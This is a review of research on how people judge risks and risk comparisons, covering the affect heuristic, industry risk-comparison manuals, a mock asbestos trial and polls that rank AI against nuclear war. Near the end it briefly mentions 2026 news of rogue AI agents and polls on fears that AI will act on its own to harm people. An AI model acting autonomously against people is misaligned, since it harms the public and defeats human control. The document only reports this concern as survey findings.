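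People may also use a general liking or disliking of a technology as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* to explain why people think something is less risky the more beneficial they think it is. In practice, though, risky activities that survive tend to have large benefits, since societies ban or abandon those that are dangerous and useless.

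In one experiment, students in Western Australia rated 23 technologies and activities for risk and for benefit, and about half of the students had only 5.2 seconds per item. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and roughly zero without it. With less time to think, people's ratings of risk and benefit came closer to reflecting a single judgement.

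Researchers gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. One text described the good safety record of nuclear plants without mentioning any benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, the targeted rating moved in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reported two larger studies that again found a strong negative relation between perceived risk and benefit across three technologies.

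The link between judged risk and judged benefit is therefore fairly secure. It is less certain that feeling causes the link, because Finucane and colleagues did not measure how much the students liked nuclear power before and after. A student could have reasoned that a safe industry is worth having without liking it any more. Either way, someone who persuades an audience that AI is riskier than nuclear power may also persuade them that it is less useful. A speaker like Gates, who calls AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and possibly more beneficial than nuclear energy, is making two claims that tend to weaken each other.

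### Risks seen alone and risks seen side by side

Most of these experiments showed people one risk at a time, whereas a risk comparison presents at least two. Christopher Hsee, one of the two researchers behind the shock experiment, argued that this changes which features count, because some are hard to evaluate without a reference point. Few people know whether 1 in 100,000 is a high or a low chance of dying, so the figure hardly affects them when they see one item alone (separate evaluation). When they see two items side by side (joint evaluation), they can at least tell which figure is larger, and the figure influences them more.

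Sunstein cites a case of separate evaluation in which different groups said what they would pay to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The average was about the same for all three. Joint evaluation, in which the same people consider more than one probability, helps less than one might hope. In one British study, people offered only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the larger cut was three times the size. In another, over 40% of respondents did not change their offer at all when the probability changed. The students who chose between drugs in Basel could look up both probabilities before each choice, but many still based their decision on which side effect was worse.

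A ranking claim forces joint evaluation, because the listener can't make sense of it without thinking about both technologies. But it only makes the features the speaker compares easier to judge. Saying that a pandemic engineered with AI would kill ten times as many people as a nuclear war, but is a hundred times less likely, makes both severity and probability easier to judge. Public claims about AI and nuclear weapons usually compare worst cases without giving the odds, which could increase neglect of probability when the catastrophe is rare. Conversely, a listener who hears only that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war may overlook how much worse it could be. These are predictions from Hsee's theory, since nobody in the experiments above heard one technology ranked against another.

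Comparisons can make people pay more attention to probability, but feeling still has a large influence. Sunstein describes studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues on radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, and from radon, which tends not to. At identical levels of risk, people saw the waste as the greater threat and were more willing to act against it. The effect of outrage was nearly as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, the effect of outrage was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference.

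Listeners often hear competing claims. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people one high and one low estimate of the same risk, attributing one to government and the other to industry. Participants gave more weight to the high estimate, whichever source it came from. Someone who hears both Gates and LeCun may therefore end up closer to Gates's view, even if they find the two equally believable.

### Neglect or values?

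Calling this "neglect" implies that people are making a mistake. The lawyer Dan Kahan, with Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, disputed that in a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's views of how society should work shape which dangers they take seriously. Individualists, who value free markets, tend to play down environmental risks because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. Egalitarians distrust industry and are more ready to believe it is dangerous. On this view, a person who isn't reassured by the tiny probability of a meltdown may understand it but object to what nuclear power stands for. Leaving the decision to experts who count deaths would remove that objection from politics.

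In his reply, Sunstein accepted that culture matters but argued that it mostly works through ordinary errors. People with similar values hear the same frightening stories and talk mainly to each other, so they come to share mistaken beliefs about facts. He thought a democratic government should respect its citizens' values but has no duty to act on their factual mistakes. In 2002 he had already granted that people reasonably care about things death counts leave out, such as unfair exposure and painful deaths, but he doubted that such concerns explain most of the disagreement between the public and experts.

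The shock experiment favours Sunstein's view, because it is hard to see what social ideal people express by paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. Kahan's view seems to fit the comparison of nuclear waste and radon better. Radon seeps out of the ground, but a company or government put the waste there, so people who react more strongly to the waste may be responding to blame. People are also responsible for AI, so listeners who are unmoved by hearing that an AI disaster is improbable may be neglecting probability, or they may resent a few companies for imposing any such chance on everyone else.

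### From stated odds to public warnings

The experimenters also told people the exact odds, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't, and accepts that focusing on the worst case may be sensible under uncertainty. Listeners who have heard how much experts' estimates for AI differ therefore have some excuse for disregarding the probability they are given.

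The stakes in the laboratory were also small and mostly imaginary. The worst outcome in any of these experiments was one person's cancer. The deaths of a billion people might stir much stronger feeling, and so more neglect of probability. They might equally seem too remote or abstract to stir much feeling, and people might then treat the danger as they treat that of a single car journey. Experiments with shocks and side effects can't show which is more likely.

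Participants in the shock and drug experiments also did not have to decide whether to believe the person giving the odds, since the experimenter had no company to protect or cause to promote. Outside the laboratory, a low probability can sound like an excuse, depending on who gives it. Sandman and colleagues found that when people are upset about a small risk, explanations from the distrusted source of the trouble may do little to calm them, and bare probabilities may do little even when they come from a trusted source. A comparison with background levels of risk, from a source people saw as trustworthy and neutral, reduced their alarm considerably.

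## Experiments on risk comparisons themselves

Almost no one in the shock and drug experiments heard a speaker compare two risks. A few researchers have tested such comparisons directly, mostly with factories, asbestos and radiation, and mostly with a speaker who wants to calm people. Much of their work began as a test of one piece of advice to industry.

### The manual for plant managers

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, wanted risk statistics for its members to use when explaining air pollution to people living near their plants. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) included the figures along with advice that Sandman later said they wrote to soften the statistics. They described 14 kinds of comparison and sorted them into five ranks. The top-ranked comparisons put the least strain on trust between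 a manager and the public.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example, for a plant that emits pollutant X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, most acceptable | The same risk at two times; a risk and an official standard; different estimates of the same risk | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
| 2 | Acting and not acting; alternative solutions; the same risk in other places | Burning the waste carries one risk, and burying it carries another |
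| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all sources of it | X would raise the town's lung cancer cases in a typical year from 500 to 500.15 |
| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; workers and neighbours; other risks from the same plant; other causes of the same illness | X causes far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5, rarely acceptable | Unrelated risks | X is less risky than driving to this meeting |

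Covello and colleagues put comparisons with unrelated risks last because of what listeners think the speaker is trying to do. A manager who compares this year's emissions with last year's is clearly giving relevant information, but one who brings up driving seems to be deciding for the audience whether the pollution is acceptable. They say the audience takes the remark to mean that the pollution must be more acceptable than driving, and that people who drive have given up their right to object to it. Neither conclusion follows from the comparison, and the second is insulting.

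Some comparisons of unrelated risks are worse than others. Comparing factory emissions to driving without a seatbelt is bound to infuriate people, because driving without a seatbelt is voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, and the emissions are none of these. Covello and colleagues thought it was just as bad, or worse, to tell a roomful of mothers that the emissions are less dangerous than the peanut butter they feed their children. Peanuts can contain aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, but people are less aware of that risk than of the risk of driving. By these standards, "AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons" would belong in the fifth rank but not among its worst cases, since ordinary people neither choose nor control either danger and can imagine both causing mass death.

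Managers who insisted on comparing unrelated risks were told to admit first that they were comparing apples and oranges and wanted only to give a sense of the risk's size. The examples came with a warning that they might "severely damage your credibility".

Baruch Fischhoff, who helped run the 1978 study that began the psychometric ratings, also had a low opinion of reassuring comparisons. His *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995) lists seven beliefs that risk managers tend to pass through, each starting with "All we have to do is". The fourth is that they only have to show people that they have accepted similar risks before. Like the National Research Council's committee, Fischhoff argues that such comparisons support few conclusions, and he adds that speakers often choose them to win acceptance for a technology they promote.

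But Fischhoff cites only the anecdotal experience of people in the field as evidence that such comparisons are unpopular. Covello and colleagues also drew their ranking from experience, and Sandman has since called some of the manual's conclusions "seat-of-the-pants" and accepted that research hasn't supported all of them.

### Testing the ranking

In one of the manual's worked cases, the manager of an ethylene oxide plant in a small Midwestern town has to explain an estimated risk of 0.007 extra cancers among 3,500 people, or about two in a million. (Hospitals use ethylene oxide to sterilise instruments.) Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups to judge 14 statements that Covello and colleagues had written for this manager. Participants played a friend of the manager who lived elsewhere, and rated the statements on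 seven measures, such as how clear and reassuring they were and how much trust they would build. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranks. Fischhoff was one of the researchers, but he still repeated the warnings about comparisons five years later.

Slovic and Covello, two of the manual's three authors, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They were particularly surprised that people had rated the comparisons of unrelated risks relatively favourably, and accepted that earlier criticism of such comparisons might have been misplaced. They also gave reasons to wait for more evidence. The study's scenario was calm and friendly, and they expected unrelated comparisons to do worse in more hostile settings. The study had tested only the manual's own wordings. Its unrelated comparison also included the disclaimer about only wanting to put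 the risk in context, which most real comparisons of this kind lack.

Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, tested the point about hostility in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). Johnson asked over 200 New Jersey residents to rate the same statements. Some read the original scenario, and others read one in which people were fighting over the safety of a factory in their own town and the manager was a stranger. Neither scenario produced the manual's ranking, even among residents who said the story made them angry, lived near industry, or often worried about pollution. More than half of the ratings were positive, and individuals ranked the comparisons so differently that Johnson doubted that any single order of preference exists.

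*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) tested the reasoning behind the ranking of comparisons. If people dislike comparisons that seem to make up their minds for them, they should dislike a comparison even more when the speaker openly tells them what to conclude. Johnson removed promises of safety improvements and other extras from the statements and gave ten of them to 303 residents. For some readers, each comparison ended with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." Contrary to the prediction, the sentence did not lower the ratings. Readers who never saw it were just as likely to think the factory manager was trying to get them to accept the risk, which fits the idea that listeners supply the argument themselves.

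People who read about a conflict and saw the acceptability sentence found the factory's risk less acceptable than people in the calm scenario did. Reading the risk comparisons raised people's estimates of the factory's benefits but did not significantly lower their estimates of its risk.

The manual's ranking predicted people's reactions no better in Japan. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* (Murakami, Nakatani and Oki, 2016) surveyed 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka in December 2015, nearly five years after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Each person read how much radioactive caesium the local diet contained, with or without a comparison from one of the manual's five ranks. Adding the fifth-rank comparison, with smoking, to the dose tripled the odds that people said they grasped the size of the risk. Adding a first-rank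 comparison, with the official food standard, doubled them. A second-rank comparison, with doses in other prefectures, made people more likely to think the risk was large. None of the comparisons made people significantly more likely to dismiss the information as highly inaccurate.

Murakami and colleagues also tested whether people understood the risk by asking how the chance of dying from a year's exposure to caesium compared with the yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. The correct answer was about a thousandth. Only one message significantly raised the odds of a correct answer, by about half. It combined a cancer estimate for the caesium with the smoking comparison. But the correct answer was also the lowest option, so a message that only made the risk seem tiny would have improved scores too.

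Two other studies asked people what they would do. Freudenburg and Rursch (1994), in *The Risks of "Putting the Numbers in Context"*, asked people whether they would vote for a hazardous waste incinerator. A simple statistical summary of its risks modestly increased support, while a comparison with the risks of smoking slightly reduced it. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* was a randomised trial on a hypothetical vaccine, which 65% of the control group said they would take. Comparing the risk of side effects with the risk of dying on the road raised that share by 2.4 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. Comparing it with the risk of dying of COVID-19 had no detectable effect, although that risk was more relevant and much larger. Adding the words "very low risk" raised the share by 3 points.

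The incinerator study is the best evidence for the manual's warning. It does not necessarily conflict with the other studies, because people can understand a comparison with cigarettes and still not want an incinerator. Roth and Johnson mostly asked people what they thought of a message, and Murakami and colleagues found that the smoking comparison helped people understand the risk but did not make them significantly more willing to accept it.

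### The asbestos trial

Unlike the studies above, an experiment that Slovic and colleagues reported in their reply to Roth included an opponent's answer to the comparison. They recruited 117 people through an advertisement in a community newspaper and asked them to act as jurors in a case modelled on real lawsuits. A company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school was accused of exposing students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. Every juror read that three years at the school would raise a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million.

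One group of 30 received nothing more. A second group of 27 also saw a table of lifetime risks per million people: 88,000 deaths from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet drink with saccharin, 41 from chest X-rays, 11 from four tablespoons of peanut butter a day, 4 from the radiation in a brick house and 0.23 from the school. An expert for the defence explained the table and said he would not be concerned about his own family attending the school.

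A third group of 60 saw all this and then read a critique by an expert for the other side. He said that the asbestos figure was an average and that exposure could be much higher during repairs. His more basic objection was that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. He argued that asbestos offered no benefit that a safer material couldn't provide and that the children had no choice about being there. He conceded that the risk might be very low.

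| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Mean perceived risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk figure | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk figure and the comparison table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The risk figure, the table and the critique | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

Jurors given only the figure rated a risk of less than one in a million just below the middle of the scale. The table lowered their ratings by about a point and cut guilty verdicts by almost half. After the critique, ratings and guilty verdicts returned almost exactly to their original levels.

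The jurors in the first group answered, saw the table, and then answered again. Their average rating fell from 3.53 to 2.13. Twenty-one of the 30 lowered their rating and nobody raised it, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty. Some may have wanted to stay consistent with their first verdict. They may also have seen no contradiction, since the charge was about unreasonable risk, and a juror can think a risk is tiny and still think a company was wrong to impose it on children.

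Slovic and colleagues urged caution about the results because the trial was artificial and the arguments were short selections from the many that lawyers could have used. They regarded the experiment as closer to a demonstration than a full study. The groups were also small, with about 16 of 30 jurors voting guilty in one and 8 of 27 in the other. The critique combined several objections, so the experiment can't show which of them pushed perceived risk back up. This matters because the objection about repairs concerns whether the figure is right, while those about benefits and choice apply even if it is.

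### Answering the critic first

Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the trial with the same materials and an older group, whose average age was 52. Both effects appeared again but were much weaker, and the comparison and the critique each changed only a minority of judgements. Age, sex and other personal circumstances mattered more, as did general beliefs about risk, such as whether exposure to a carcinogen is bound to cause cancer.

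He also added a version in which the defence expert raised the likely criticisms and dismissed them as wrong, irrelevant or unavoidable. Jurors who then read the critique moved back much less, or not at all. Johnson calls this "inoculation", because a weak dose of the counterargument seems to protect people against the full one. The design doesn't rule out another explanation, that a speaker who is open about a comparison's weak points may seem more honest.

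*Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (Johnson, 2004) tested several formats on 309 people in another version of the trial. Giving deaths in one unit or several made no difference. Comparing the hazards on more than one dimension, for example by adding injuries and illnesses to deaths, made people more worried about the asbestos. Concern about asbestos and two general beliefs about carcinogens explained 33% of the variation in how people judged the case. Adding participants' personal characteristics and every feature of the comparisons raised this only to 36%.

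These experiments were part of a larger project for New Jersey's environmental agency, which wanted to know whether its own comparisons worked. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003) also reports on two focus groups with 22 people in all. Participants spontaneously objected to comparisons between industrial pollution and smoking or driving, much as Covello and colleagues had predicted. They were uneasy about comparisons that concerned decisions by companies and governments, which they felt they didn't control, but they wanted comparisons that would help with their own choices, such as whether to drink tap or bottled water.

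People in a room together rejected comparisons that people filling in questionnaires rated positively. Johnson suggests that comparisons may be received better in writing than in person, though he has only anecdotes to support this. Most accounts of comparisons failing badly come from large public meetings. An angry neighbour at a meeting can also point out what is wrong with a comparison, as the critic in the asbestos trial did.

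Even first-rank comparisons often had little effect. When Johnson and Caron Chess told people how much of an industrial chemical was in a drinking water source, it made no difference whether the level was just above or just below the official standard. People were highly concerned either way, and about half of those living near factories doubted that the government set such limits properly. In the Japanese survey, people who trusted the central government had twice the odds of accepting the risk from food, while no comparison raised those odds by more than about a quarter.

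Johnson found that people cared more about efforts to reduce a risk than about its size. They responded particularly well to promises to keep looking for ways to lower it, though these promises aren't risk comparisons.

### When the comparison is meant to alarm

Nearly all these speakers were trying to make a risk look small, whereas someone who says that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons is trying to make one look large. Covello and colleagues briefly discussed the second case. They advised companies with a serious risk to admit it, offer comparisons that show how serious it is, and concentrate on what they are doing about it, but they did not test this advice.

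The best evidence on alarming comparisons comes from the experiment on radon and nuclear waste that Sunstein described. In *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998), 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina read a news story about radiation in some houses and imagined that one was theirs. They then received a test result from an independent expert whom the story presented as trustworthy. The researchers summed the answers to four questions about the threat into a score from 4 to 23, and the answers to four questions about what people would do into a score from 4 to 20.

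| Story and information | Perceived threat | Intention to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radon, 40 in 1,000 chance of lung cancer | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Radon, 400 in 1,000 chance | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| Radon, 20 times the normal background level | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 100,000 chance of lung cancer | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 1,000,000 chance | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Nuclear waste, 200 times below normal background | 10.9 | 12.2 |

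In the radon story, some homeowners read that their level was 20 times normal, while others with the same level read about a 40 in 1,000 chance of cancer. The comparison with normal levels raised worry about as much as a tenfold increase in the chance did. It also raised intentions to act, but not by enough to pass the study's strict significance test. In the nuclear waste story, the comparison that reduced alarm also significantly lowered intentions to act. Comparisons can therefore alarm people as well as reassure them, though in this experiment reassurance had the clearer effect on intentions.

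Both comparisons set a level of radiation against the normal level, included a number, and came from a trusted expert. Claims about AI and nuclear weapons lack these advantages, except perhaps the trusted speaker. The researchers also mention an earlier test of explanations for a public guide to radon, in which it made virtually no difference which comparison people read or whether they read one.

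Some of the problems the manual describes probably do not apply to warnings about AI. Comparing pollution with driving offends people because it implies that they are inconsistent, but comparing AI with nuclear weapons does not, since few listeners accept nuclear weapons the way they accept cars. However, every claim that one risk is greater also makes the other look smaller. To somebody who fears nuclear war most, Gates's remark that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing" could seem to minimise that fear. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites research showing that comparisons can backfire when they seem to trivialise people's concerns, and that people judge them largely by whether they trust the source. No experiment here tested whether a warning can offend people by seeming to trivialise their concerns.

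Listeners' suspicion about the speaker's purpose probably does carry over to alarming comparisons. In his checklist *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Sandman (1993) asks whether a comparison is likely to seem self-serving and whether it tries to pre-empt the decision about what is acceptable. An alarming comparison can do both. For example, people often argue that governments control nuclear weapons strictly, that AI is more dangerous, and that governments must therefore control AI at least as strictly. The critic in the asbestos trial could raise nearly the same objection to this argument. It has the same gap as the argument from driving, because how strictly to control something also depends on its benefits and on what the controls would achieve.

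The asbestos results suggest that a speaker should expect that speech and answer it in advance. For example, a speaker who ranks AI above nuclear weapons could first acknowledge that nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, then explain why that does not settle the matter. This may keep more of the audience on the speaker's side than leaving the objection for an opponent to raise. For reassuring comparisons, Sandman (2004) similarly recommends in *How to Do Risk Comparisons* that speakers say how a risk is smaller and how it is larger, or place it between a bigger risk and a smaller one, so that people feel informed rather than pressured. For AI, that might mean saying that a nuclear war seems more likely this year but that a runaway AI system could be harder to stop. In Johnson's asbestos trial, comparing risks on several dimensions made people more worried, which would defeat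 the purpose of a company trying to reassure them but might help a campaigner.

People may also take more from a comparison than the size of the risk. Bostrom (2008), in *Lead is like mercury*, reviewed interviews and other studies of how people think about lead paint, climate change and smallpox. People often reasoned about one hazard from what they knew of another. When judging how to test for lead paint and deal with it, some thought of radon and others of mercury, so they reached different views of the options. A listener who accepts that AI is worse than nuclear weapons may therefore picture treaties, inspectors and guarded stockpiles, whether or not these would work for software that people can copy.

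## Polls that rank AI against other dangers

People who hear that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons often already have their own ranking of dangers. Pollsters have collected such rankings for at least a decade, usually by asking what is most likely to cause human extinction. Likelihood is only one meaning of "riskier", but the answers show roughly what an audience believes before hearing the claim.

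In August 2025, the polling company YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 American adults a list of eleven possible causes and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis. A zombie apocalypse got 3%, a rough indication of how many people were not answering seriously.

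In the poll, 55% of Americans chose nuclear war and 16% chose AI, so at least 39% chose nuclear war but not AI. These people presumably think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity. At most 16% chose AI but not nuclear war. Everyone else chose both or neither, so the poll doesn't show which they consider more likely.

### How the format changes the answer

Two American polls from April 2023 are useful for comparing question formats because they cover the same country in the same month, though they are too old to show what people think now. YouGov asked 1,000 people to rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 people to choose the most likely cause. A year later, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down three causes without giving them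 a list.

| Poll | What people did | Nuclear war or weapons | Pandemic | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated each threat (share at least somewhat concerned) | 66% | 53% | 46% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Chose up to three from a list | 55% | 26% | 16% |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Wrote down three, with no list | 42% | 37% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose one from a list | 42% | 8% | 4% |

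In the same month, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race and 4% called it the most likely cause of human extinction. These figures are compatible. If 100 people all think that nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity and AI a 4% chance, and each can choose only one cause, nuclear war gets 100 votes and AI gets none. If each can choose three, both may get 100. The 4% shows that few people put AI first, but it doesn't show that people think AI is a tenth as dangerous as nuclear war.

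People are also less likely to name AI when they have to think of it themselves. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Britons, which offered a list and up to three choices, 17% chose AI. A year later, Elsey and Moss asked without a list and found about half that share, even though nearly all their respondents gave three answers and YouGov's gave about two on average. The share naming climate change rose from 38% to 58%. Elsey and Moss suggest that extinction by AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that people think of it but worry about looking silly.

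There is a little evidence that some people hide their views about AI risk in polls. Rethink Priorities asked Americans what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% said they believed it themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own view, or they may have misjudged everyone else's.

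When respondents aren't given a list, the researchers also have to decide which answers belong together, and this can change which danger comes first. Climate change was the top single category in Britain, ahead of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. But many people had just written "war". When Elsey and Moss combined all mentions of war and such weapons, the total was 75%, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems.

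Some changes to a question affect the answers much less. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 Americans asked about extinction from AI straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this would make people more worried. YouGov's second poll removed the earlier questions, listed AI with eight other possible causes, and skipped the question about concern for anyone who had already called extinction by AI impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

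### What "concerned" measures

Ambiguity in the word "concerned" could explain part of the gap between 46% and 4%. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may take it to mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% said only a little or not at all.

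YouGov's 2023 ratings also changed with the wording. AI ranked fifth of nine for concern but seventh for likelihood, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. An "act of God" ranked third for likelihood, at 62%, but lower for concern, at 42%, perhaps because some believers don't regard it as a bad thing.

People can also be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction itself. Of the same respondents, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, three points fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. This is illogical, because AI ending the human race is one way the human race could end. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" causing the end of the human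 race, and 41% were concerned. A speaker who names AI may therefore get a stronger reaction than one who talks about technology or extinction in general.

Other polls have measured likelihood and severity separately. The appendix to GovAI's 2019 report gives Americans' ratings of 15 global risks on both. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest average impact (3.04) but nearly the lowest likelihood (49%). Harmful consequences of AI tied for the lowest likelihood (45%) and had the second-lowest impact (2.29). These answers predate ChatGPT and cover any harm from AI, so they are weak evidence of opinion today. But they show that the public can regard a danger as both unlikely and extremely serious, which a single ranking would hide.

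Polls that don't make people choose between dangers can make very different ones look alike. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, commissioned a 2024 survey of 10,659 people in the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. *Existential threats* reports that 76% considered climate change a significant threat, 71% pandemics and 60% AI. The 58% figure for nuclear weapons is the share who saw them as a source of insecurity, so the results don't show that people in these countries fear AI slightly more than nuclear weapons.

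### Party politics

When people have a limited number of choices, support for AI depends on what else they want to choose. In YouGov's 2025 poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI:

| Cause of extinction | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| Robots / AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |

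More than half of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, while most Republicans had that choice free for something else. Elsey and Moss suggest the same explanation for an odd result in Britain. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party whose manifesto had not raised the risks of AI, tended to be the most likely to name AI.

Polls that ask only about AI show the opposite. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

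These results could both be right if Democrats are more worried about AI but still put climate change ahead of it. They could also reflect a real change after August 2025. Only a new ranking poll would show whether AI has moved up the list, because the 2026 polls discussed below covered AI on its own.

### What a war did to the rankings

The clearest case of an event changing a ranking comes from Britain. YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016) found that 38% thought nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of extinction, with climate change on 31%. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults the same question, and the two were almost level at 43% and 42%. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war had risen to 61%, while climate change was on 41% and the other causes had barely changed.

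The share choosing nuclear war could rise by 18 points without lowering the share for any other danger because people could choose up to three causes and many had been choosing fewer. If they had been allowed only one, every new vote for nuclear war would have come from another danger. In a single-choice poll, a fall in AI's share after an international crisis might therefore mean only that people found another danger more pressing.

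People may have been responding to vivid news, but the invasion also gave them good reason to think nuclear war more likely, so the 61% wasn't necessarily an overreaction. Part of the increase lasted, with nuclear war still at 55% in Britain in 2023.

In September 2026, news outlets reported on rogue AI agents, and company heads called for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry that month. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings may have changed how people see AI's future dangers more than how they expect it to affect them personally.

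### Concern about AI in 2026

American concern about AI was growing before September. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey, found increasing concern about AI in daily life, particularly among young adults, and more worry about jobs. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked Americans to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

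Polls about the survival of humanity gave results from 27% to 73%. The lowest came from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine *The Argument*, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The political news outlet *Politico* commissioned another poll, which The Express Tribune covered in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

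| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico* | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference, though opinion may also have shifted over the summer. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity could say that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are very concerned, without contradicting themselves. The 63% in the *Politico* poll combines 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

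Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers from AI concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so the 33% figure doesn't mean that most people dismiss that danger.

### Worry without priority

In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Another 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

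Thinking that AI is likely to cause extinction seems to make almost no difference to which issues people vote on, or at least to which ones they name to pollsters. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, roughly one in 13 (about 2 percentage points) named AI among their top two issues. Of the other 73%, roughly one in 18 (about 4 points) did. These ratios are approximate because of rounding. Still, about two-thirds of the voters who named AI seem not to have expected it to cause extinction, and presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

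Part of the explanation is that a respondent can be very concerned about AI, war, the climate and hospital waiting lists all at once, but can name only two top issues, so an issue that everybody ranked third would score zero.

Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. As evidence, the magazine notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. YouGov's 2025 poll fits this view, since 62% of Americans thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about its effect on their current job.

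People may also think they have plenty of time. In 2023, 9% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% said so for the next fifty. In the same poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more worried in daily life, and this expectation made more difference to their worry than whether they expected extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people feel they can do something about it.

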